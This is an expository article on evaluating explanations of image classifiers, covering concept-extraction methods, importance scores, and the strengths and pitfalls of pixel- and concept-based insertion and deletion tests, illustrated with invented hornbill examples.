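# Insertion, deletion and sparsity tests for concept-based and pixel-based explanations

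## What does it mean to test an explanation of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "hornbill", "motor scooter" or "espresso". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled pictures by adjusting internal weights. ResNet50, a network used often in this research, has about 25 million weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why a photograph scored high for "hornbill". Explanation methods are meant to show why a trained classifier made a prediction, in a form people can understand, such as a map of the pixels that mattered or a list of visual features. But two methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, and both may look sensible, so researchers also need ways to test the explanations. In this literature, a test usually means removing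 or adding the parts that an explanation ranks highest and recording how the classifier's score changes.

### Three explanations of one hornbill

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph that a network classifies as a hornbill because of the attribute "yellow beak". Three kinds of explanation could accompany this prediction.

The oldest kind of explanation is a heatmap, or attribution map. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, defines an attribution method as a function that takes a classifier and an input and returns one number for every variable in the input, with higher numbers for more important variables. For the hornbill, the result would be a coloured overlay, probably brightest around the head. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022)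 points out that heatmaps for bird species usually highlight the head or upper body, so the maps for different species look almost identical. A reader learns that something about the head mattered but has to guess whether it was a colour, a texture or the shape of the bill.

A ranked list of concepts fills that gap. A concept here is a pattern that the network responds to across many images. The list for the hornbill might put "yellow beak" first, "black plumage" second and "foliage" far below them. But the list doesn't include locations, so if a yellow fruit hangs beside the bird, the reader can't tell whether the network's response to "yellow beak" came from the beak or the fruit.

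The remaining option is to give each concept its own heatmap, so that "yellow beak" comes with a map that should be bright on the bill and dark elsewhere. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can help explain a wrong prediction. A ResNet50 had labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", and an ordinary heatmap did not show why. CRAFT identified two concepts and located each in the picture: "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear while shovelling snow. For each concept, the method produces a direction inside the network and a set of image crops that activate it strongly, and a person names the concept after looking at the crops.

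### Finding concepts and scoring them

We can define such a direction by first splitting the classifier f into two parts, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). The encoder h turns an image x into activations a = h(x), a list of p numbers, and the head g turns the activations into class scores. (Some papers swap the letters g and h.) If the split is just before the last layer of a ResNet50, p is 2,048. Stacking the activations of n images gives an n × p matrix A. Most concept methods split the network at a late layer, because early layers respond mainly to edges and textures and later ones to objects and their parts.

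*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the main concept-based methods all find concepts in the activations and then score how much each concept contributes to the output.

In the original version a person did the finding. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, specified a concept by collecting example images, say of stripes. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the activations of these examples from those of random images, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector, or CAV. This works only for concepts that somebody thought to ask about. Later methods derive the concepts from the activations themselves, by looking for two smaller matrices such that

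A ≈ UVᵀ.

Each column of V is one of k concept vectors. Each row of U holds one image's concept coefficients, which measure how strongly each concept is present. For a single image, this gives a ≈ u₁v₁ + … + u_kv_k. All the methods minimise the reconstruction error ‖A − UVᵀ‖², the sum of squared differences over all entries, but they place different constraints on U and V.

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced ACE in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. ACE cuts images into segments and groups them with K-means clustering. Each segment belongs to exactly one concept, so each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, and each concept vector is the average activation of its cluster. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be at right angles, VᵀV = I, and permits negative coefficients. It achieves the lowest reconstruction error for a given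 k, but it finds directions of variation, so it can miss a dog's head if every image in the set shows one. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative entries in U or V, so concepts can only add to one another, which tends to produce recognisable parts. CRAFT uses NMF, as does ICE, which Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network ψ that computes the coefficients from the activations, U = ψ(A), and limits how many can be nonzero.

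Fel and colleagues compared PCA, NMF and K-means on ten classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. On a ResNet50, the reconstruction error relative to the size of the activations was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means. When they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images, PCA's concepts changed far more than those of the other two methods. They chose NMF as the best compromise. Even the lowest of these errors is large, which means the concepts leave out a good part of the activations, and the head's output may well depend on that part.

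A concept can also help to reconstruct the activations without mattering to the prediction. Fel and colleagues mention grass in photographs of St Bernards: describing the activations may require a grass concept, although the network might recognise the dog just as well without it. As an invented example, suppose the hornbill photograph has only three activations, a = (2, 3, 2), and there are two concepts, "yellow beak" with v₁ = (1, 0, 1) and "foliage" with v₂ = (0, 1, 0). Then a = 2v₁ + 3v₂, so foliage has the larger coefficient. But if the head computes the hornbill score as a weighted sum of the activations, with weights (2, 0.1, 1), the beak contributes 6 to the total score of 6.3 and foliage only 0.3.

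Several importance scores put a number on such contributions, and most of them began as ways of scoring pixels. For concept i with coefficient uᵢ:

- TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) is the fraction of a class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly in the direction vᵢ.
- The total Sobol index multiplies all coefficients by random factors between 0 and 1, and gives the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every factor except the i-th stays fixed.
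- Gradient times input is uᵢ multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with uᵢ.
- Integrated Gradients averages that rate along a straight path from a baseline to the actual coefficients, and multiplies the average by the distance uᵢ travelled.
- Occlusion is the drop in the output when uᵢ takes a baseline value, often zero.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it.

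Every importance score here except TCAV produces a heatmap when applied to pixels instead of coefficients. In the hornbill case, with a baseline of zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all give 6 for the beak and 0.3 for the foliage because the head is linear. The Sobol indices are 0.998 and 0.002. TCAV gives both concepts its maximum of 1, since a step towards either raises the class score and TCAV doesn't measure by how much. Some authors use the name TCAV for the raw gradients, which are 3 and 0.1. The choice of importance score therefore determines whether the beak ranks far above the foliage or ties with it.

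### Convincing and faithful explanations

Asking people which of these rankings makes sense to them measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. It doesn't measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language processing whose vocabulary has spread to vision. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending and believes the unfaithful reasons shown alongside the prediction.

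A heatmap's appearance is not a reliable guide to whether it shows what the network uses. Fel describes a network that identifies cats by the grass around them. A faithful heatmap would highlight the grass, so a test that compared it with the outline of the cat would give it a low score even though it was correct. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found the opposite problem in an experiment that Fel also describes. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and some methods still produced coherent heatmaps when no learned weights remained. Those methods may mostly have been tracing the contours of the image.

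Concepts raise the same difficulty. When Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to the Inception-V3 network, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The network could have learned jerseys as a cue, since 48 of the 50 training images the researchers inspected contained one. A ranking that goes against common sense is therefore not necessarily an error in the method.

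Studies with people are still useful if it is clear what they measure. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to spot the odd one out among six image segments, five of which came from the same concept. The participants were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with concepts that humans had labelled. This is good evidence that people find the concepts coherent, but the study didn't test whether the network's output depends on them. The evaluation of CRAFT by Fel and colleagues comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Participants studied a network's predictions with explanations, then predicted its answers on new images. When the network was telling huskies from wolves, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations scored 1.53 times as high as people who had seen none. With two species of fox the ratio was 0.87, so the explanations, if anything, hindered people. An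 unfaithful explanation should do badly on this task, but so would a faithful one that nobody could understand.

The two properties can also conflict in the design of a method. Zhang and colleagues fed reconstructed activations through the head and checked how often the predicted class stayed the same. PCA did best on this measure, with NMF close behind, but participants in their study found NMF's concepts easier to interpret.

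### Why the tests intervene

An ordinary trained network has no known correct explanation, so if people's judgement cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, comparison with a correct one cannot settle it either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes the absence of a correct explanation to the fact that a model's decision process is not directly observable. That needs qualifying for an image classifier, since anyone with the weights can inspect every multiplication. But there is no agreed way to translate millions of multiplications into statements such as "the beak mattered twice as much as the plumage". The training labels do not supply one, because they record that the picture shows a hornbill and give no reasons. Human annotations of beaks and wings record where the parts are, not what the network used.

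Researchers therefore fall back on indirect measures, but they have not agreed on which to use. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) reviewed seven concept methods and found that each came with a new measure of its faithfulness, and that nobody had compared the measures.

Most of the measures nevertheless test a prediction that the explanation implies about the network's output. If an explanation ranks "yellow beak" above "foliage", removing the beak should lower the hornbill score more than removing the foliage. That prediction can turn out false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which is about language models, argues that any check on an explanation must be one the explanation could fail. A check that no explanation could fail would support all of them equally. Intervening also keeps human taste out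 of the evaluation, because the network's output determines whether the prediction held.

A test can remove the beak from the image by painting over its pixels, or from the activations by setting its coefficient to zero, rebuilding the activations as uVᵀ and running only the head. In the invented case above, removing the beak from the activations lowers the score from 6.3 to 0.3, and removing the foliage the same way lowers it to 6. Deletion tests remove every item in the ranking, one after another, while insertion tests start with everything removed and add the items back. Kumar and Ahuja distrust all such removals and prefer a surrogate, a simple function meant to compute the network's output from the explanation alone.

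Their distrust concerns what removal leaves behind. A hornbill with a grey patch for a beak is unlike any picture in the training set, so the patch may lower the score as much as the missing beak does. FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds, avoids most of this problem because the software can render the same scene again without a bird's beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail. Elisha and colleagues use it because it supplies a ground-truth importance for every part. That ground truth also comes from an intervention, since a part counts as important if the score drops when it is removed. But the removal is clean, whereas with a photograph of a real hornbill somebody has to decide what to put where the beak was.

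## How do insertion and deletion tests work on pixels, and where do they mislead?

Most pixel tests replace the removed pixels with a flat colour. The practice began in 2015, when Sebastian Bach and colleagues, in the paper that introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, flipped the highest-ranked pixels in small images of handwritten digits and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Wojciech Samek and colleagues extended this "pixel flipping" to photographs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trace the later removal tests to that work.

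Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the test the form that most later papers use, along with the names "deletion" and "insertion". They wanted a score that did not depend on human annotation. Their deletion test runs as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their score in the heatmap, highest first.
2. Give the classifier the unaltered photograph and record the probability of the class under study.
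3. Replace the next batch of pixels with the baseline, such as black, and record the probability again.
4. Repeat until the baseline fills the whole image.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area is good, because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels in the same order, so there a large area is good. If p₀, p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities after 0, 1, …, n batches, the trapezoid rule gives

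area = (p₀/2 + p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁ + pₙ/2) / n,

which always lies between 0 and 1.

The RISE paper also presents a heatmap method called RISE, which hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives each pixel the average class probability over the trials in which that pixel was visible. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion. Grad-CAM, a popular method that builds a heatmap from the activations and gradients of a late layer, scored 0.123 and 0.677, so RISE did better on both tests.

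### A worked example

Suppose the hornbill photograph consists of four patches (beak, head, plumage and foliage), and a heatmap ranks them in that order. Blacking out the patches in this order lowers the classifier's probability from 0.90 to 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and finally 0.05. The area under the curve is (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.025) / 4, or about 0.32.

A different heatmap can change only the three middle readings, because every order starts with the full photograph and ends with the same black image. The table adds invented readings for two more orders and for insertion onto a black canvas.

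| Ranking | Probabilities during deletion | Deletion area | Probabilities during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beak, head, plumage, foliage | 0.90, 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.05, 0.55, 0.80, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.68 |
| beak, plumage, head, foliage | 0.90, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.05, 0.55, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.69 |
| foliage, plumage, head, beak | 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.32 |

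Reversing the first ranking more than doubles its deletion area and swaps its insertion and deletion scores. The scores swap whenever both tests use the same baseline, because inserting patches in one order produces exactly the same images as deleting them in the reverse order. Insertion is therefore equivalent to deleting the lowest-ranked patches first.

Researchers compute the curve in different ways. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, average the probabilities after each removal and leave out the starting value, which would turn the 0.32 above into 0.21. The difference almost vanishes with hundreds of small steps. They also list studies that stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, adds that the result also depends on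 the size of the batches and on whether the test uses the predicted class or the true one. The choice of class matters whenever the classifier is wrong. Even if a map correctly shows why a network classified a photograph of an astronaut as a shovel, deleting the map's top pixels could raise the probability of "astronaut".

### Why the two tests disagree

Deletion tests whether the highest-ranked pixels are necessary for the prediction, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. When an image contains redundant evidence, pixels can be sufficient without being necessary. If a photograph shows two hornbills, for example, blacking out one may hardly lower the probability, even though either bird alone may be enough to restore the prediction.

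The first two rankings in the table disagree more mildly. Putting the head second gives the better deletion score, and putting the plumage second gives the better insertion score. Neither ranking is a mistake, because in this invented case losing the head matters more once the beak is gone, while the plumage adds more when the beak is already visible.

The same split appears between real methods. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, introduced HSIC, a heatmap method named after the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. It divides the image into a grid, hides random cells, and measures how strongly the output depends statistically on whether each cell is visible. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50, HSIC beat RISE on deletion (0.105 against 0.114) but lost on insertion (0.481 against 0.554). The pattern was the same on the three other networks they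 tried.

Novello and colleagues attribute this to how sharp the maps are. HSIC's maps are sharp, so deleting the first few batches of pixels removes the decisive region and the probability collapses. RISE's maps are more spread out, so its early insertions include secondary evidence from around the object, which helps the network when the rest of the image is blank.

They checked this by varying HSIC's own grid on another network, MobileNetV2. With a 6 × 6 grid, insertion was 0.402 and deletion 0.097. With a 10 × 10 grid, which produces sharper maps, insertion worsened to 0.340 and deletion improved to 0.090. A 9 × 9 grid scored between the two on both tests. The method and the network stayed the same, so this is better evidence than the comparison with RISE, although a finer grid also makes each cell's importance harder to estimate. Tuning the grid size to improve one score would worsen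 the other.

One response, used in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), is to subtract the deletion area from the insertion area and report a single number. Maps that do reasonably well on both tests score well, but the number doesn't show which test a map does well on.

### The choice of baseline

Petsiuk and colleagues already knew that the replacement value mattered, so they used a different one for each test. They blurred the canvas for insertion because sharp-edged regions on a plain background can create false evidence. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They reported that the blurred canvas gives every method a higher insertion score, which probably explains part of the gap between the 0.727 they measured for RISE and the 0.554 Novello and colleagues measured from a black canvas.

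The choice of baseline affects some methods' scores more than others, which changes how the methods rank. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found this in *Back to the Baseline* when they computed deletion scores for more than 15 heatmap methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using baselines such as noise, black, the average colour and shuffled pixels.

They also showed that the problem does not depend on the complexity of neural networks. If a linear model has two pixels with values 6 and 1 and weights 1 and 3, the pixels contribute 6 and 3 to a total score of 9. With a baseline of zero, removing the first pixel first takes the score from 9 to 3 and then 0, while the other order gives 9, 6 and 0. The best ranking follows value times weight, which gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all compute for a linear model.

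Now suppose that "removing" a pixel means darkening it by 0.5. Darkening the first pixel first gives 9, 8.5 and 7, and darkening the second first gives 9, 7.5 and 7. The best ranking depends only on the weights, so the plain gradient does best, although it came last under the other baseline. Picard and colleagues prove a general version in which the baseline adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel. This noise raises the score wherever the weight is positive, so the order they call optimal for deletion should be reversed. Their main conclusion still holds, because the ideal order still depends only on the weights.

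Both baselines are reasonable, but they measure different things. Setting a pixel to zero measures how much it contributed compared with a black pixel, while shifting it slightly measures how sensitive the output is to that pixel. A deletion score therefore reflects how well a heatmap captures the quantity its baseline measures, and a method may score worse because its designers meant it to capture the other quantity.

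### Images unlike any in training

Hooker and colleagues measured how much of a network's drop in accuracy can come from the unfamiliar look of altered images rather than missing evidence. A ResNet50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the altered photographs, and the original network failed mainly because the images looked unfamiliar.

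The size of the effect depends on the type of network. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) removed random patches from small photographs and compared a ResNet50 with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The ResNet50 changed its predictions after far fewer patches were removed. Because the patches were chosen at random, this difference had nothing to do with the quality of any explanation. A steep deletion curve may therefore partly reflect an architecture that is sensitive to missing patches.

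Unnatural images are a bigger problem for insertion than for deletion, because insertion starts from the most unnatural image. Picard and colleagues estimated how unusual each altered image was by comparing its activations with those of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from images far from the training data, while most of the area under the deletion curve came from images close to it. Novello and colleagues prefer deletion for this reason.

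Across 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations on a ResNet50, insertion ranked the methods much more consistently than deletion did. Picard and colleagues think this is because the maps that bring the network back to familiar images soonest score best on insertion, whatever the baseline. If so, the stable ranking is less reassuring than it looks, because it mostly reflects how quickly a map makes an image look normal again. With a vision transformer, the insertion ranking was slightly unstable too.

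A better baseline would remove the information and keep the image realistic, but these aims conflict. Picard and colleagues found that the standard baselines that removed more information also produced less realistic images. Networks can also make confident predictions on "blank" images. Most of the baselines they tested led to confident predictions when they filled the whole frame, and *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that entirely black inputs can produce high confidence.

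Generative models can fill a deleted region with realistic content, but that content may be the evidence the test was supposed to remove. Picard and colleagues use the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the test removes it, but the generative model fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings. The network still predicts "husky", and the faithful map gets a poor score.

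They propose their own baseline, a separate image for each network, found by searching for a natural-looking image that brings the activations before the last layer as close to zero as possible. This improved the trade-off between removing information and staying realistic. However, each network needs a new search, which may not find the best image, and the resulting images look so different between networks that no two networks are tested in quite the same way.

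### Shapes that reveal the class

The shape of a mask can itself affect the classifier's output. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that in insertion, an oval region on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier, whatever the region contains. In deletion, if a heatmap traces a hornbill precisely, blacking out its top pixels leaves a hornbill-shaped hole, and a network that responds to outlines may still recognise the bird. A map of scattered dots leaves no such outline. The deletion score can therefore penalise a map more the more accurately it outlines the object.

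This leak becomes worse if a network can learn from it, which is a problem for the best-known repair.

### What the repairs cost

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with grey, trains a network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because this network was trained on images with grey patches, a fall in accuracy should come from lost information.

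An experiment on an artificial dataset shows how retraining can correct a misleading deletion test. Only 4 of the 16 features carried any information, and the researchers used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until the researchers began removing the useful features.

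In ROAR tests on photographs, heatmaps from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. The same methods had appeared to work when tested without retraining. Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, clearly beat the random ranking. Both combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared by averaging their squares and VarGrad by taking their variance.

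The study took a great deal of computing, with five networks trained on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 training runs. Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge, and Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argue more forcefully in *EvalAttAI*, that the retrained network is not the one the heatmap explains. Suppose the original network relied entirely on the beak. After the beak is removed from every training image, a new network can learn to recognise hornbills by their plumage, so accuracy stays high and the correct heatmap fails the test. ROAR measures whether the removed pixels held information that a retrained network could not replace, which is useful to know about a dataset but does not show what one particular network used.

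Retraining also lets the new network learn the shape of the removed regions. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that this "class information leakage" occurs when the fill is a fixed colour, because the network can then locate the mask and predict the class from it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that heatmaps with less information about the network's decision can score better under ROAR, and that blurry maps have an advantage.

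In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) addressed both the leak and the heavy computation of retraining with ROAD ("remove and debias"). ROAD fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the edges of the hole are hard to detect. They report that retraining then made little difference to how methods ranked. The rankings with and without retraining had a rank correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were (1 means identical order). They could therefore skip retraining, which cut computation by up to 99%.

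But agreement with ROAR supports ROAD only if ROAR is itself reliable, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that ROAD shares some of ROAR's biases. ROAD is also limited to images, since it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* tested ROAD on more varied networks and datasets and found that its rankings were no more consistent than those of simple baselines. Rankings in that benchmark changed greatly with the network, the dataset and the protocol, but stayed stable between checkpoints of the same training run.

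The easiest correction is to compare each curve with one from a random ranking. Nielsen and colleagues ran deletion and insertion on 5,000 small photographs, removing or restoring up to 45% of the pixels in steps of 5%, and then normalized each method's accuracy by the accuracy under a random order. This takes one extra test and accounts for the damage that any removal does, but not for the damage particular to one map. A random order scatters grey dots over the whole image, while a typical heatmap produces one compact hole, and a network may react quite differently to the two.

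Nielsen and colleagues still found that deletion and insertion contradicted each other. Their alternative, EvalAttAI, adds a faint copy of the heatmap to the image instead of removing pixels, then records how much the accuracy falls. This keeps the images close to the originals. But a small step along the gradient changes the output more than any other step of the same length, so the test is biased towards the plain gradient, which ranked first.

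None of these repairs has replaced the original tests. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), a paper on a heatmap method, still reports deletion and insertion scores but warns that the tests rely on inputs the model was never trained on. Researchers in 2026 mostly try to limit this problem by varying the tests' settings. For example, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses two kinds of replacement and measures how much the scores differ.

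### Heatmaps built to score well

Since the tests need only a ranking and a classifier, a researcher can search for the ranking that scores best. In *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) divide an image into regions and rank them step by step, choosing those that most increase a combined objective that includes the classifier's confidence. They report average improvements of 36.3% in insertion and 39.6% in deletion. Yoshikawa and Iwata instead fine-tune the classifier so that existing heatmap methods score better on it. The classifier remains highly accurate, but the explanations now describe the fine-tuned version rather than the original.

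Optimising a heatmap for these tests may not make it more faithful. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* optimised heatmaps for the insertion curve and then examined the network's hidden computation. A high insertion score shows that the chosen pixels are sufficient to restore the class score along one particular sequence of altered images. The network may reach that score by a different internal route from the one it took on the original photograph, a problem the paper calls pathway rerouting.

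*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2024) challenged the tests with SHAPE, a heatmap method designed to score well even though people would find its maps useless. SHAPE reverses RISE by averaging the drop in class probability over trials in which a pixel was hidden, rather than the class probability over trials in which it was visible. It does not optimise the scores directly. The resulting maps were mostly blotches spread across the picture, and the maps for two unrelated classes could look almost identical.

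SHAPE still beat Grad-CAM and its successor, Grad-CAM++, on both tests and on all three networks. On a ResNet50, SHAPE scored 0.771 on insertion and 0.104 on deletion, while Grad-CAM scored 0.684 and 0.223. RISE scored about the same as SHAPE on that network, at 0.769 and 0.091. SHAPE did much better than RISE on a ResNet101 and slightly worse on VGG16. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that evaluation still needs human judgement.

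It makes sense that SHAPE and RISE score almost the same, because with the same masks and enough trials they would rank the pixels identically. Let q be the chance that a pixel is visible in a trial, V the average probability when it is visible, which is what RISE computes, and H the average when it is hidden. The overall average, m = qV + (1 − q)H, is practically the same for every pixel. SHAPE's value for a pixel is the original probability minus H, and since H = (m − qV)/(1 − q), this value rises exactly when V does. The differences between the methods come from their settings and from chance. RISE shows about half of the image in each trial and SHAPE only about a tenth, which probably makes SHAPE's maps noisier.

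The experiment compares two versions of nearly the same measurement, one readable and one not, and the tests give them similar scores. This is good evidence that a high score doesn't make a heatmap useful to people, but weaker evidence that the scores are wrong about the network, which may respond to scattered patches of an image. Chowdhury and colleagues relied on their own judgment that the maps were unreadable, and report no study with other people.

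## How can a concept be removed from or added to an image?

A concept-based test removes everything in an image that belongs to one concept, such as all of a hornbill's plumage, in a single step, whereas a pixel-based test removes the highest-ranked pixels wherever they are. Researchers first cut the image into segments, assign each segment to a concept and order the concepts by importance. They then hide or reveal the segments one concept at a time and record how often the network predicts the right class. This is an image-space test because it edits the image itself, and the network's activations change only as a result.

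### From regions to concepts

In 2017 Piotr Dabkowski and Yarin Gal looked for two kinds of region in an image. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) calls them the "smallest destroying region", whose removal stops the network from recognising the class, and the "smallest sufficient region", which is enough on its own for the network to recognise it. Ghorbani and colleagues used concepts instead of regions when they tested ACE in 2019. Their "smallest sufficient concepts" are the smallest set that is enough for the network to predict the class, and their "smallest destroying concepts" are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong.

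Finding the smallest set exactly would require trying every combination of concepts, and 25 concepts have more than 33 million combinations. Ghorbani and colleagues instead went through the concepts in order of importance, starting with the most important, as deletion and insertion tests do with pixels.

The ACE experiments used Inception-V3 and 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, ACE takes 50 training photographs and divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It resizes each segment to the network's input size, fills the empty space with grey, and records the network's activations in a late layer. K-means then groups the segments into 25 clusters. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster, discards clusters that are small or come from only a few photographs, and ranks the rest by TCAV score.

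The test used 1,000 validation images from the same classes. Ghorbani and colleagues segmented the images in the same way and assigned each segment to the concept whose examples had the most similar activations. Adding the top five concepts brought accuracy to about 80% of its original level. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

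These figures need a baseline, because five concepts can cover a large part of a photograph and hiding any large part damages the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore also plotted the curves for a random order and for the reverse of the importance order. If the ranking captures importance, removing concepts in that order should destroy the prediction sooner than removing them in random order, and removing them in reverse should take longer than random.

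They also tried a looser form of insertion. For each class, they made 100 images by scattering examples of its four most important concepts at random over a blank background, then checked whether the network recognised the class. It did so for more than 80% of the images in 20 of the classes, and for more than 40% in over half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. So for classes such as "zebra", a few patches of the right texture were enough, without the animal's shape.

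### Contributions that add up to the class score

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, object that ACE segments images without using the network it explains, that resizing and padding the segments produces unnatural inputs, and that its rules for discarding clusters lose an unknown amount of information. Their method, MCD, finds concepts directly in the network's activations and keeps track of what those concepts miss.

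In MCD, a concept can be a plane or a higher-dimensional subspace rather than a single direction, so it can cover related patterns such as a beak seen from the side and from the front. MCD collects the activations at every location in a late layer, groups those that lie near a common subspace, and uses PCA to find directions that span each group. It then adds the orthogonal complement, a subspace containing everything at right angles to all the concepts.

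The activations φ of any image now split in exactly one way into a part for each concept and a part for the complement. If only a linear layer with class weights w follows, the class score splits too:

φ·w = φ¹·w + φ²·w + … + φ^⊥·w.

Vielhaben and colleagues call this the completeness relation. It holds exactly, apart from a constant that the final layer adds for each class.

Suppose the hornbill's activations are (3, 3, 1) and the class weights are (2, 0.1, 1). The concept vectors are the ones from the earlier example, (1, 0, 1) for "yellow beak" and (0, 1, 0) for "foliage". The two concepts account for 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) = (2, 3, 2), which leaves (1, 0, −1) for the complement. The dot product of each part with the weights is 6 for the beak, 0.3 for the foliage and 1 for the complement. These add up to the class score, 7.3.

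The sum would come out right for any choice of concepts, since the complement absorbs the rest. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the concepts are good ones. For that, MCD has a completeness score,

η = 1 − |w^⊥|² / |w|²,

where w^⊥ is the part of the class weights that lies in the complement. In the example, |w|² is 5.01 and |w^⊥|² is 0.5, so η is 0.90. In their main experiments Vielhaben and colleagues added concepts only until η reached 0.5, so by this measure half of what the final layer uses remained outside the explanation. With subspaces this took 4.8 concepts per class on average, and with PCA's single directions it took 147. The subspaces had 44 dimensions on average, however, so each of those few concepts was a much bigger object.

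### Counting pixels instead of concepts

To test the concepts, Vielhaben and colleagues assigned every location in the image to the concept most active there, then removed the concepts in order of their contribution to that image. They left locations unchanged where the complement was most active. They filled each hole using a classical inpainting algorithm rather than grey, so that the surrounding picture continued into the gap. They left out the insertion test because no simple algorithm can paint a realistic picture when nearly everything is missing.

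For the MCD curves, they also changed the horizontal axis from the number of concepts, which Ghorbani and colleagues had used, to the share of pixels removed. An invented example shows why this matters. Two methods explain the same hornbill photographs, which the network classifies with an accuracy of 0.90. One finds a single concept, "whole bird", and the other divides the same pixels into three concepts.

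| Method | Concept removed | Pixels removed so far | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | whole bird | 40% | 0.15 |
| Three concepts | beak | 5% | 0.50 |
| Three concepts | head | 13% | 0.25 |
| Three concepts | plumage | 40% | 0.15 |

The first method looks better if we count concepts, since removing one lowers accuracy to 0.15, while the second method needs three removals. But the second method lowers accuracy to 0.25 after removing only 13% of the image. If we interpolate linearly between the measurements, the average accuracy over the first 40% of pixels removed is 0.53 for the first method and 0.30 for the second. The second method locates the evidence in the beak and head, where it is concentrated, and its score reflects this only when we count pixels.

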